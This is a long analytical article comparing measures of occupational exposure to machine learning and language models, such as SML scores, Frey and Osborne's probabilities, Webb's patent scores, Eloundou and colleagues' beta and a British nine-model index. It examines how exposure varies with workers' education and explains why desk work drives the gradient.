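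This reversal is possible because a group can be rare at the very top of a ranking and common just below it. Suppose that 5% of men with a postgraduate degree are in the top tenth and 45% are in the top third, while the figures for the least educated men are 10% and 25%. The more educated men are then less exposed when exposure means being in the top tenth, but more exposed when it means being in the top third.

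The gender difference probably reflects the jobs open to people without much schooling. Women in this group often do clerical work, which scores high, while men more often work in construction or extraction, where many jobs score low. A man's score therefore rises if he leaves a building site for an office job, while a woman who goes from working as a receptionist to practising medicine gets a lower score.

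Neither set of cut-offs is clearly better. Thirds include every worker, but their boundaries fall in the crowded middle of the ranking, where a few hundredths of a point can move an occupation into another group. Using tenths leaves out most workers, though it does pick out occupations whose scores really differ. Tenths also have boundary problems. Eight of the 42 high-exposure occupations listed in the preprint, including photographers and insurance underwriters, score between 3.586 and 3.596, just below the stated cut-off. Relating education directly to the score would make groups unnecessary.

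At least one of the Canadian scores is almost certainly wrong. Police officers score 1.72, but no task in the 2018 US data scored below 2.38, and an average of task scores can't be lower than the lowest of them. The mistake probably arose when the team calculated the scores or converted them to Canadian categories. Police officers also appear among the lowest-scoring occupations in the 2025 slides. This one occupation is too small to explain the gender difference, but the error shows that the study's very narrow confidence intervals leave out an important source of uncertainty. The interval for the most educated men is only 2.33 to 2.41 because it accounts for the sampling of workers but not for errors in the SML scores.

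The choice of version matters for policy. In 2026, Boskov still used the top and bottom tenths and concluded that education and skills are protective. That conclusion fits the estimates for women in both versions, but in the 2025 article the most educated men were more exposed than the least educated. The Canadian evidence on pay is also mixed. Jetha and colleagues' July 2024 report cites an earlier Canadian study that found no direct correlation between an occupation's median hourly wage and its exposure to machine learning. The Institute for Work & Health found the highest exposure among middle earners.

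### Few graduates, highest scores?

The strongest evidence that exposure falls as education rises comes from the education that jobs require. In the preprint's high-exposure group, 74 percent of workers were in jobs that need a high school diploma or only short training, and fewer than 4 percent were in professional or managerial jobs. In the low-exposure group, the figures were 21 and 24 percent. The highest-scoring Canadian occupations include records management technicians (3.73), travel counsellors (3.71) and accounting clerks (3.68). Database analysts (3.63) are one of the few high-scoring occupations that usually require a degree.

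The contrast in workers' own schooling is weaker, because many people in these jobs have more education than the work requires. Forty-six percent of workers in the high-exposure group had at least a college diploma or bachelor's degree. The gradient would therefore be steeper in a study that used job requirements than in one that used college share.

Even the gradient by job requirements appears only at the top of the ranking. When the Institute for Work & Health compared thirds of the ranking, managers and workers in semi-skilled jobs were the two most exposed groups. At the bottom, family physicians (3.34) and chemical engineers (3.30) score close to concrete finishers (3.28) and plasterers (3.18).

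The few dozen occupations with the highest scores, most of them clerical or sales jobs, generally employ few graduates, but this pattern does not hold across the whole workforce. In the 2018 US data, the gradient by pay is too shallow to predict much about any one occupation. In Canada, scores consistently fall as education rises only among women. Scores also differ widely among jobs that require no degree, such as travel counsellor and plasterer.

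## How other exposure measures vary with education

SML has one of the weakest education gradients among exposure scores. Other scores have steeper gradients. Exposure tends to fall with education on scores for robots or for computerization in general, and to rise with education on scores for language models. The scores also differ in who did the rating and what they rated, so differences between the technologies may not explain all of the disagreement.

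### Frey and Osborne's probabilities

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability of computerization for 702 US occupations. The bookkeeping forecast of 97 percent or more comes from the 2017 journal version. They kept the form of Autor and colleagues' equation but divided labor by whether its tasks are susceptible to computerization rather than whether they are routine. Since machine learning needs no explicit rules, they counted many nonroutine tasks as susceptible. They described three "engineering bottlenecks" that still protected workers. Robots struggled to perceive and handle irregular objects in cluttered places such as homes. Programs could produce novelty, but nobody could specify what makes a new idea valuable. Computers were also poor at negotiation, persuasion and care.

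Experts labeled the occupations they felt confident about, and a statistical program called a Gaussian process classifier learned from those labels to estimate a probability for each of the others. These probabilities are far more spread out than SML scores. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) matched 681 of the occupations to their own data in *GPTs are GPTs*. A quarter of these had a probability of 0.07 or less, and another quarter had 0.88 or more.

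About 47 percent of US employment was in occupations that Frey and Osborne considered at risk of computerization. They found a strong negative relationship between this risk and both pay and education. The gradient largely follows from the bottlenecks to computerization, since creative and social tasks are more common in graduate jobs. In one of their examples, a dishwasher is more susceptible than a public relations specialist because washing dishes takes little social intelligence.

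The social bottleneck has since weakened. Frey and Osborne cited the Loebner Prize as evidence for it. In this annual contest, judges exchanged typed messages with a program and a person and had to tell them apart. Programs had failed to convince the judges even in this simplified setting. Language models now hold long written conversations, and the order of the two occupations has reversed. Public relations specialists are among the five most exposed occupations in Eloundou and colleagues' main human ratings, while dishwashers have no exposed tasks.

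### Patents for robots, software and AI

In a 2020 paper, the economist Michael Webb measured exposure by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation, instead of using expert judgment. For example, if many robot patents describe machines for welding seams, an occupation whose workers weld seams gets a high robot score. Webb used the same method to calculate separate scores for robots, software and AI, each on a percentile scale up to 100.

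The British study *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) compares Webb's three scores with an index of exposure to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. Graduates rank far above less educated workers on that index. Its rank correlation was −0.47 with Webb's robot score, −0.005 with his software score and 0.31 with his AI score.

These figures suggest that as education increases, robot exposure falls, AI exposure rises modestly, and software exposure changes little. This evidence is indirect, because two scores can be correlated without having the same relationship to schooling. But the robot result would make sense if robot patents mostly concern physical work, which graduates do less often.

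Some researchers changed their view of who was exposed when they separated AI from other automation. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019) write in *What jobs are affected by AI* that the most consistent finding in the field had been that automation would hit the least well-off hardest. They had reached the same conclusion in an earlier report, using forecasts from the McKinsey Global Institute, and had expected better-educated workers to be largely unharmed. To measure exposure to AI alone, they used Webb's score.

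The main advantage of using patents is that they do not depend on raters' opinions about jobs. But they record what inventors tried to protect, and many inventions never reach a workplace. Webb's AI patents also predate ChatGPT, so his AI score mostly covers earlier machine learning. Its modest correlation with the British index is therefore unsurprising.

### Abilities instead of tasks

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans took the abilities that a job requires as their starting point. O*NET rates every occupation on 52 of them, including written comprehension and physical strength. As the Federal Reserve's *Educational Exposure to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged how closely each ability was related to an application of AI, such as language modeling or image generation. An occupation's score is the weighted average of those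 judgments:

A = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₂x₅₂) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₅₂)

Here x is the average judgment for an ability, and w reflects how prevalent and important the ability is in the occupation. Suppose raters scored language modeling's link to written comprehension at 0.9 and its link to physical strength at 0.1. A job with a weight of 4 on comprehension and 1 on strength would score (3.6 + 0.1) / 5 = 0.74 on these two abilities. With the weights swapped, it would score 0.26.

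The published scores are standardized, so 0 is the average occupation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The Federal Reserve matched them to the jobs of US college graduates surveyed between 2013 and 2021. Graduates averaged 0.76 for language modeling, with a standard deviation of 0.55, and 0.56 for image generation. If the language modeling scores followed a bell curve, about one graduate in twelve would work in an occupation with below-average exposure.

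The value of 0.76 compares graduates, weighted by their numbers, with an average across occupations. It doesn't measure the gap between graduates and everyone else, because the survey covered only graduates. Still, a value that high is hard to reconcile with a flat or negative gradient.

Among graduates, exposure varies widely by field of study. The Federal Reserve sorted majors into nine categories and measured how far each was from the average category, in standard deviations. For language modeling, mathematics and computer science scored 1.10, economics and business scored 0.89, and biological and health sciences scored −2.02. Engineering was slightly below average for language modeling (−0.15) but had the highest exposure to image generation (1.67). A bachelor's degree is therefore associated with high exposure on average, but much less so for people who studied nursing or biology than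 for those who studied accounting.

### Time saved by language models

Eloundou and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked whether access to a language model would at least halve the time a task takes without lowering its quality. Each task got one of three labels:

- E0, no exposure, if the model would save less time than that or make the work worse.
- E1, direct exposure, if a chatbot alone would be enough.
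- E2, indirect exposure, if it would take additional software built on the model, including tools that handle images.

The researchers and contract annotators applied the labels to O*NET's detailed work activities and to some of its tasks. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, separately labeled every task. The annotators knew language models well but came from few occupations, so, like the SML raters, they often judged work they had never done.

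The labels give three scores for each occupation. The lowest, α, is the share of tasks labeled E1. The main score, β, adds half the share labeled E2 to α, and ζ adds the full share. If a job has ten equally weighted tasks, with two labeled E1, four labeled E2 and four labeled E0, then α is 0.2, β is 0.4 and ζ is 0.6.

The following averages group occupations by the education that people typically need to enter them.

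| Typical entry education | Human α | GPT-4 α | Human β | GPT-4 β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formal credential | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| High school diploma | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Postsecondary certificate, no degree | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Some college, no degree | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Associate's degree | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Bachelor's degree | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
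| Master's degree | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Doctoral or professional degree | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 0.43 |

The main exposure score clearly rises with education up to the bachelor's level, regardless of who did the rating. Human raters gave jobs that need a bachelor's degree more than twice the exposure score of jobs that need a high school diploma, and nearly five times that of jobs with no education requirement. The small group of jobs that need some college but no degree is an exception, with higher exposure than jobs that need an associate's degree.

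The education gradient in exposure to a chatbot alone (α) depends on the rater. GPT-4's α is 0.17 for bachelor's-level jobs and 0.13 for high school jobs, a difference of 0.04, while the human ratings differ by 0.14. The human and GPT-4 α scores have a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.59 for β. In GPT-4's ratings, then, most of the graduates' extra exposure depends on software that developers still had to build in 2023.

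Job zones, which also count experience and training, show a similar pattern. In the five-zone system then in use, average human β rose from 0.06 in zone 1 to 0.16, 0.26 and 0.47 in zones 2 to 4, then fell to 0.43 in zone 5. Eloundou and colleagues also calculated the percentage of workers in each zone whose occupation had a β above 0.5. It rose from zero in zone 1 to 6, 11 and 35 percent in zones 2 to 4, then fell to 26 percent in zone 5.

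Those percentages of workers are less reliable than the averages. The employment figures for the zones add up to about 203 million, well above the roughly 158 million jobs in the United States in 2021. Some workers are probably counted more than once, because several O*NET occupations can share one category in the employment statistics. The averages in the table do not have this problem because they count each occupation once.

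An occupation's rank can differ greatly between exposure measures. Animal scientists had the second-lowest SML score of any occupation in 2018, yet human raters put them among the five occupations most exposed to language models, with a β of 0.78.

### Several scores for the same occupations

Researchers have also compared the scores directly, so differences in the set of occupations cannot explain conflicting results. Acemoglu, Autor, Hazell and Restrepo plotted the Felten, SML and Webb scores against each occupation's position in the wage distribution in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), a study of online vacancies. Autor and Thompson reproduce the chart alongside other exposure estimates in their lecture slides, *Expertise* (2026). All three scores are called AI exposure, but the chart shows each as a separate curve.

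That choice is sensible because the scores are built from different inputs. Felten and colleagues used crowdsourced judgments of abilities, the SML raters judged activities against a list of features, and Webb used no raters. The chart is limited because it uses pay as a stand-in for education.

Eloundou and colleagues tested how well the older scores, together with pay, predicted their own. Each estimate holds the other variables constant. An occupation 50 points higher on Webb's robot score had a human-rated β about 0.19 lower, a large difference when the average was 0.29. Frey and Osborne's probability also had a negative association with β. SML had a positive association, but an occupation one standard deviation higher on the version of SML they used (a typical difference between occupations) had a β only about 0.04 higher.

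The older scores and pay together accounted for 61 to 73 percent of the variation in exposure to language models, depending on who rated the tasks and how the question was worded. The new score therefore overlaps heavily with the old ones, even though its education gradient differs from some of theirs. SML and β can be positively correlated even if one falls with pay and the other rises, because the correlation is far from perfect. Eloundou and colleagues noted that higher exposure in better-paid jobs was contrary to the results for machine learning in general.

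Eloundou and colleagues found mostly no association between their exposure scores and the Felten score after controlling for the other measures, but Henseke and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between the Felten score and their British index. The two teams used different versions of the Felten score, from 2018 and 2021, and the British correlation has no controls. Either difference could explain the conflicting results.

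### Nine language models rate British jobs

Henseke and colleagues provide the most detailed recent evidence on schooling, because their data describe individual workers. In the British Skills and Employment Survey, workers rate the importance of up to 44 activities in their jobs, so two workers with the same job title can have different scores.

Nine language models from three companies rated each activity in each of 25 broad occupational groups, 1,100 combinations in all. For each combination, a model estimated the probability that generative AI would save at least a quarter of the time a typical competent worker spends on the activity, either directly, through additional software or through image processing. As in β, direct exposure counted in full and the other kinds counted half. The researchers then averaged the ratings for each of 5,784 workers surveyed in 2023 and 2024, weighting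 each activity by the importance the worker gave it, and ranked the workers by their averages.

Graduates ranked 25.3 percentile points above workers whose highest qualification was at secondary level. Workers with less education ranked 11.9 points below the secondary group. The full spread of about 37 points was as large as the gap between the higher- and lower-skilled halves of the occupational scale, and much larger than the differences by age. Women and men had almost the same average rank.

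Differences in occupation accounted for nearly all of the education gap. When Henseke and colleagues compared people within the same detailed occupation, graduates' lead shrank from 25.3 points to 2.7. The same comparison reduced every group difference that was initially statistically significant by at least 86 percent on average across the nine raters, and by at least 65 percent for the rater with the smallest reduction.

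This result follows partly from how the index works. Everyone in a broad occupational group gets the same ratings for the same activities, so coworkers' scores can differ only because of how important they consider each activity. Graduates could still have reported a very different mix of activities from their less educated colleagues, but for the most part they did not. This is reassuring about US studies, which usually have to give every worker in an occupation the same score.

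The size of the gap is more certain than the level of exposure. The nine models ranked the combinations fairly similarly, with correlations between pairs of models from 0.74 to 0.92, but the levels of their scores differed widely. Fewer than 0.1 percent of British jobs scored above 0.5 with one model, compared with 38 percent with another. The reported share of graduate jobs that are "highly exposed" could therefore depend almost entirely on which model the researchers used.

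Averaging nine models reduces their individual errors but not the errors they share. All nine were probably trained on articles about which jobs AI will affect, so their scores may partly reflect a common opinion. Henseke and colleagues checked for this by comparing their index with both versions of Eloundou and colleagues' score. The correlation was 0.76 with the human ratings and 0.75 with GPT-4's, so the index matched GPT-4's ratings no more closely than it matched people's. But people read the same articles, and the test cannot detect a bias that humans and models share.

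The survey's 44 activities also cover only about a third of working hours overall, and only 17 percent among machine operators and drivers. The index in effect treats the remaining hours as equally exposed to the ones covered. This probably overstates exposure for someone who spends most of a shift operating machinery, so the true gap between graduates and manual workers could be larger than the ranks imply.

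The index may measure desk work in general rather than AI in particular. Across occupations, its correlation with the share of people who work mainly from home was 0.82. Exposure to any technology that mostly helps people who read and write at a computer would rise with education in much the same way.

A similar ranking appears outside Britain. Henseke and colleagues applied the method to an OECD survey with different questions, and the resulting index had a correlation of 0.94 with the British one across combinations of occupation and industry. In 22 countries, workers in the groups that ranked high in Britain also tended to rank high based on their own answers, even among people with the same schooling and measured literacy.

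### Which occupations' work reaches Claude

Exposure measures based on actual use don't require guessing what a model could do. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) compared O*NET's education requirements for 670 US occupations with exposure rates from the Anthropic Economic Index, which is based on conversations with Claude. Exposure tended to rise with required education, with a rank correlation of 0.425 (95 percent confidence interval 0.36 to 0.49).

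A correlation of 0.425 means required education accounts for about 18 percent of the variation in the exposure ranks, but average exposure still differs widely between education levels. Occupations that require at least a bachelor's degree had an average exposure of 12 to 13 percent, and 70 to 72 percent of them had some recorded use. Occupations that require little preparation had an average exposure below 1 percent.

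These records contain no information about users' schooling or experience, and Fan describes the result as a pattern among occupations that cannot be applied to individual users. About one conversation in eight is coursework, so a student who asks for help with a chemistry problem may add to the apparent exposure of chemists.

The data also come mainly from one company's product. They include little from employers that ban Claude or pay for a competitor's assistant, and little about work that people cannot easily put into a chat window. Low use could mean that AI does not help with a task, that workers have not tried it, or that they use something else. Fan also gave each occupation equal weight, so the correlation does not describe the average worker.

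British workers' own reports avoid some of these problems, since they cover any software that the worker recognizes as AI. Henseke and colleagues divided workers into five equal groups by exposure and held education, age, sex, ethnicity and region constant. In the most exposed group, the predicted share using AI at work rose from 31 percent in late 2023 to 47 percent in the first half of 2024. In the least exposed group, it fell from 9 percent to 7 percent. More exposed workers were therefore more likely to use AI, even among people with similar schooling. However, workers may not recognize AI that their employer has built into ordinary software.

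### McKinsey's estimates before and after generative AI

When different scores show different education gradients, the difference could come from the technology or the method. McKinsey's 2023 estimates help separate these effects because they apply the same approach with and without generative AI. The chart *Technical automation potential with and without generative AI in the US* gives the percentage of work that technology could automate at each education level in both cases, based on the middle of McKinsey's range of scenarios.

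| Education | Without generative AI | With generative AI | Increase, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No high school degree | 54% | 63% | 9 |
| High school diploma or equivalent | 51% | 64% | 13 |
| Some college | 48% | 64% | 16 |
| Associate's degree | 45% | 62% | 17 |
| Bachelor's degree | 36% | 60% | 24 |
| Master's, PhD or higher | 28% | 57% | 29 |

Without generative AI, automation potential fell steadily with education, and the least educated group was 26 points above the most educated. With generative AI, the least educated group was still higher, but by only 6 points.

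This is consistent with the positive gradients on language-model scores. McKinsey's totals include older technologies, which could already automate about half of the work of people without a degree. The amount that generative AI adds rises with each level of education, from 9 points at the lowest to 29 at the highest. Exposure therefore rises with education if a study measures only what generative AI adds, but may still fall slightly if it measures everything machines could do. Reports that graduates are now "more exposed" than other workers are often unclear about which kind of exposure they cover.

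The estimates reflect expectations in 2023. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and modest revisions could close or reverse the 6-point gap.

### Does exposure keep rising up to the doctorate?

In most of the language-model evidence, exposure stops rising at about the bachelor's level. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, average β was 0.47 for jobs that need a bachelor's degree, 0.46 for a master's and 0.41 for a doctoral or professional degree. GPT-4's ratings for the same three groups were 0.51, 0.44 and 0.43. Fan found that average use was nearly the same across occupations that require a bachelor's degree or more. Britain's two most skilled occupational groups were only 4 percentile points apart in exposure, and two of the nine raters ranked them in the opposite order.

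The dip at the top is small and may reflect the mix of jobs more than the length of study. Jobs that need a doctoral or professional degree include many in health care, where workers examine and treat patients in person. The low scores of health and biology majors in the Federal Reserve's data fit this explanation. Mathematicians are also highly educated, but GPT-4 rated all their tasks as directly exposed, so the average of 0.41 is a poor guide to the exposure of either a surgeon or a mathematician.

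The ratings also depend on when they were made. Eloundou and colleagues' annotators applied the rubric with reference to the models then available through ChatGPT, which did not yet include GPT-4. They gave some advanced work a low rating because models of that time did it badly. Newer models are much better at technical reasoning, so new ratings might show no dip. McKinsey's 2023 estimates already suggested this, since generative AI raised them more for people with postgraduate degrees than for those with a bachelor's.

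The table compares the measures and includes SML and its correlation with pay for reference. Where no direct figure for education is available, the table gives the measure's rank correlation with Henseke and colleagues' index, which rises steeply with schooling.

| Measure | Technology | Direction as education rises | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Computerization, including machine learning and mobile robots | Falls | Strong; correlation with the British index −0.58 |
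| Webb, robots | Robots in patents | Falls | Moderate, indirect evidence; −0.47 |
| Webb, software | Conventional software in patents | Little or no gradient | Indirect evidence; −0.005 |
| SML, 2018 | Machine learning before language models | Falls slightly | Weak; correlation with pay −0.14 |
| McKinsey, without generative AI | Older automation technologies | Falls | Strong; from 54% to 28% |
| McKinsey, with generative AI | All automation technologies in 2023 | Falls slightly | Weak; from 63% to 57% |
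| Webb, AI | AI in patents before ChatGPT | Rises | Modest, indirect evidence; 0.31 |
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Language modeling | Rises | Probably strong; graduates 0.76 standard deviations above the average occupation |
| Eloundou and colleagues, human β | Language models and software built on them | Rises to the bachelor's level, then dips | Strong; 0.10 with no credential, 0.47 at bachelor's level, 0.41 at doctoral or professional level |
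| Henseke and colleagues | Generative AI | Rises | Strong; graduates 25.3 percentile points above secondary level, 2.7 within occupations |
| Fan | Recorded use of Claude | Rises to the bachelor's level, then levels off | Moderate; rank correlation 0.425 |

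## How task content produces the gradient

Scores such as SML and β rate tasks and do not use schooling as an input. An education gradient appears because workers with different schooling do different tasks, and some of those tasks score higher than others. The gradient's sign depends on how graduates and other workers divide the tasks between them, and on which tasks the scoring rule rates higher.

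Frey and Osborne's negative gradient is a simple example. According to Steele and Cruz, six of the nine O*NET variables that Frey and Osborne treated as obstacles to automation describe social skills or creativity, which graduate jobs tend to need more, and the other three describe dexterity or awkward positions.

### A credit authorizer and an archeologist

In the 2018 suitability for machine learning (SML) scores of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, credit authorizers have 3.78 and archeologists 3.11. The score weights 23 statements equally, so raters would produce this gap of 0.67 by marking the archeologist's average task one point lower on about 15 of them.

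A credit authorizer decides whether a customer may borrow money or charge a purchase. The inputs are mostly numbers already stored on a computer, such as income, debts and past payments. The output is an approval, a refusal or a credit limit. It can take years to find out whether a loan will be repaid, but a lender has records of thousands of finished loans that a program can learn from. Most applications resemble earlier ones, and the lender can absorb some mistakes because it spreads the losses over many customers.

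An archeologist's work produces far fewer cases with known outcomes. Each site has its own soil and history, and digging destroys the layers, so nobody can repeat an excavation to test another approach. An account of how people lived at a site may draw on pottery, seeds, soil and written documents, and colleagues may still dispute it decades later. Fieldwork also requires mobility and dexterity, which are both obstacles under the criteria.

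Both jobs mix tasks that suit machine learning with tasks that don't. Sorting photographs of pottery fragments into known types suits it well, while calming a customer who has just been refused credit does not. The published averages don't show how much each task or statement contributed, so the criteria explain the gap only in general terms. But the criteria don't include having a degree, so an archeologist who had learned the work without going to college would get the same score.

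### Clerical work and manual work

Jobs that employ few graduates include some of the work most suited to machine learning and some of the least suited. Clerks process large numbers of standard documents, and their employers keep the results. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* lists administrative work, using computers, selling and analyzing data among the activities of occupations that combine high SML scores with many automation patents. Routine inspection fits the criteria too. A camera can photograph each part on a production line, and the inspector's past decisions to accept or reject parts can serve as labels.

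Massage therapists (2.78) and plasterers (3.14) also need no bachelor's degree, but their work produces little data a program could learn from. A therapist feels where a muscle is tight and adjusts the pressure, but nobody records what the therapist felt or did. A plasterer works on walls that differ in shape, dampness and condition. Both jobs also require manual skill.

A newer index, from *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), uses similar criteria and divides such jobs even more sharply. It estimates how easily developers could improve a language model at each O*NET task through reinforcement learning, in which software practices a task and is rewarded for good results. A language model rated almost 18,000 tasks on eight features, including whether someone can verify the result, how quickly feedback arrives and whether developers can simulate the setting cheaply.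 Tasks that need a physical body automatically scored zero.

On the resulting scale of 0 to 100, data entry keyers score 76, payroll clerks 75 and credit authorizers 71. Dishwashers, stonemasons and housekeeping cleaners score zero, and construction jobs average 8. Office and administrative jobs average 53, nearly as high as computer and mathematical jobs (56), although most office jobs need no degree and most computer jobs do.

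Scores on this index show no clear overall trend with pay. The average rises from 34 in the lowest-paid tenth of jobs to 43 in the eighth tenth, then falls to 39 in the highest-paid tenth. Across occupations, after accounting for seniority, the association with pay was too small to distinguish from zero. The 2018 score was also only weakly related to pay. Criteria that favor regular, measurable work put clerks near the top and manual workers near the bottom, so their scores partly offset each other in any average for less educated workers.

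### A worked example with two scoring rules

Suppose all work consists of three types of task: records work (completing and checking standard documents), analysis (open-ended research, writing and planning) and manual work. The shares and scores below are invented.

| Task type | Share of work, people without a degree | Share of work, graduates | Score, 2018-style rule (1 to 5) | Score, language-model rule (0 to 1) |
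|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records work | 40% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.6 |
| Analysis | 10% | 70% | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Manual work | 50% | 10% | 3.2 | 0.0 |

If g is the share of a task type in graduates' work, n is its share in other workers' work and s is its score, the difference between the two groups is

G = (g₁ − n₁)s₁ + (g₂ − n₂)s₂ + (g₃ − n₃)s₃

The two rules give these results:

- 2018-style rule: (−0.2 × 4.0) + (0.6 × 3.2) + (−0.4 × 3.2) = −0.16
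- Language-model rule: (−0.2 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.6) + (−0.4 × 0.0) = +0.24

People without a degree do more records work and more manual work than graduates. The 2018-style rule scores records work higher than everything else, so exposure falls with education. The language-model rule, applied to the same work, scores manual work lower than everything else, so exposure rises with education.

The mix of jobs within an education group also matters. Suppose people without a degree spend 15 percent of their time on records work, 10 percent on analysis and 75 percent on manual work. Their average under the 2018-style rule drops from 3.52 to 3.32, just below the graduates' 3.36, and the gradient turns slightly positive. The contrast between clerical and construction jobs may have affected the Canadian results for women and men in the same way.

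### Why language-model scores favor desk work

The example follows common practice in giving manual work a zero. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-estimates exposure for language models that can also operate a browser. It tells its raters to label a task unexposed if more than half of it is physical or requires in-person contact that text and browser actions can't replace. Eloundou and colleagues labeled the clearly physical activities themselves and left the rest to their annotators.

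SML scores a task by a plain average of 23 statements, so a single physical obstacle has little effect. Under the newer rules, the same obstacle can reduce the score to zero. This choice produces much of the positive education gradient, because graduates do less manual work. The choice is reasonable for a chatbot, which cannot do physical work.

Manual work also explains much of the agreement between newer measures. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found a correlation of 0.91 between their index and GPT-4's β across all tasks. The correlation fell to 0.38 when they included only tasks that can be done on a computer. The same restriction lowered the correlation with the human version of β from 0.85 to −0.10. The measures all give dishwashers low exposure, but they differ on much of the work that graduates do. Writers and physicists, for example, rank higher on β because a language model can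 save them time even when nobody can easily verify the result.

Workers' ratings suggest that job families differ more in how many of their tasks a language model can help with than in how well it does those tasks. Mertens and colleagues asked people with relevant experience whether they would accept the output of 41 models released between 2023 and 2025. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) compares the results across 22 job families. The share of tasks on which a model might save at least a tenth of the time varied fivefold, while the share of answers that workers accepted on those tasks ranged from 50 to 69 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives the share of all tasks that a model completes acceptably, which ranges from 12 percent in construction to 52 percent in computer and mathematical jobs.

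Eloundou and colleagues also estimated how skills relate to exposure. They rescaled O*NET's ratings of each skill's importance to run from 0 to 1 and entered them all in one regression. Each coefficient is the estimated difference in exposure between an occupation where the skill matters least and one where it matters most, holding the other skills constant. The table shows the coefficients for six of the eleven skills, based on human ratings of exposure.

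| Skill | Chatbot alone (α) | Main score (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 0.637 | 0.623 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.153 | 0.470 |
| Writing | 0.368 | 0.467 |
| Mathematics | −0.127 | 0.161 |
| Critical thinking | −0.264 | −0.196 |
| Science | −0.114 | −0.230 |

These are large effects on a score that averages about 0.30. The coefficient for mathematics changes sign because much of its exposure depended on software that developers would have to build around the model. The printed coefficients for the broadest score, ζ, contain an error. Since β is exactly halfway between α and ζ, its coefficients should be halfway between theirs, but those for mathematics and reading comprehension are not. The first few entries in the ζ column appear to have moved up by one row.

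The negative coefficients for science and critical thinking may seem to contradict the positive education gradient. But each coefficient compares jobs that need the other skills equally, while real graduate jobs tend to need more of many skills at once. Take an occupation that is 0.5 higher than another on reading comprehension, writing, critical thinking and science. Its predicted β is higher by

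0.5 × (0.470 + 0.467 − 0.196 − 0.230) = 0.26

Reading and writing therefore outweigh the other two skills. The dip in exposure at the doctoral level could have the same cause, since research jobs rely unusually heavily on science. The coefficients reflect what raters thought the models of early 2023 could do, so the two negative ones are probably the most out of date.

### Education as a stand-in for physical demands

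If desk work explains most of the gradient, education should add little information about an occupation once its physical demands are known. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) provides a related test, although its outcome is working conditions instead of exposure. It combines 21 O*NET items on hazards, unpleasant surroundings, repetition and lack of discretion into a score for each of 754 US occupations, with higher scores meaning more of these conditions.

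Within the same broad job family, an occupation with exposure one standard deviation higher, as measured by GPT-4's β, scored 0.35 standard deviations lower on the index. Yu then added other characteristics to the model for the 736 occupations with complete data.

| Characteristics held constant | Change in condition score per standard deviation of β |
|---|---|
| Job family | −0.343 |
| Job family and physical demands | −0.093 |
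| Job family, physical demands, job zone and median wage | −0.095 |

Accounting for climbing, kneeling, bending and standing removed almost three-quarters of the association. Adding required preparation and pay then made almost no difference. The final 95 percent confidence interval, −0.214 to 0.023, includes zero. Exposed jobs therefore seem to have better conditions mostly because people do them at desks.

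The order in which Yu added the variables matters. Physical jobs usually need less schooling, so adding job zones first might have removed much of the association. Physical demands also overlap with some of the conditions in the index, such as cramped workspaces. But they do not explain the whole association, which was still −0.186 (interval −0.320 to −0.052) after all the adjustments when the Felten score replaced β. A direct test would estimate the education gradient in exposure before and after accounting for physical demands.

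Yu's results also suggest that repetition does not separate exposed from unexposed jobs. Workers in high-β jobs clearly had more freedom to set their own tasks and priorities, but the evidence that they did less repetitive work was weak. Similarly, when Eloundou and colleagues compared human-rated β with older measures, it was 0.11 lower for each additional standard deviation of routine manual work but 0.04 higher for each additional standard deviation of routine mental work, holding the other measures constant. Autor and colleagues had classed both ledger clerks and assembly workers as routine, but the two jobs have very different language-model scores.

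Education is an especially poor guide to exposure in the skilled trades. The National Academies note that many workers acquire expertise through apprenticeships and experience instead of formal education. In Eloundou and colleagues' human ratings, occupations that require an apprenticeship had an average β of only 0.04, compared with 0.42 for those that require no on-the-job training. Long training prepares electricians for physical work, so their exposure is low, whereas accountants are highly exposed because they train to work with documents.

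### Long chains of reasoning

In 2018, research, law and engineering scored lower because they involve long reasoning, which was difficult for machine learning. Language models have since removed much of this barrier for work whose answers someone can check. METR, which tests AI systems, gives models tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of tasks that the leading models could complete doubled every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found rapid improvement in capabilities relevant to AI research and development. Such work is only a small part of what graduates do.

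Progress has been slower where quality is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answer. It is harder to apply to decisions such as choosing a research question, because it may take years to learn whether the choice was good.

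Test results may also overstate how much reasoning models can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts based on tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecast tasks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as those Google observed. These figures concern research tasks at two companies, where the work is messier than a test and may depend on things nobody has written down. They give reason to doubt that a model can take over a researcher's whole job, but they are consistent with rapid progress on well-defined parts of it.

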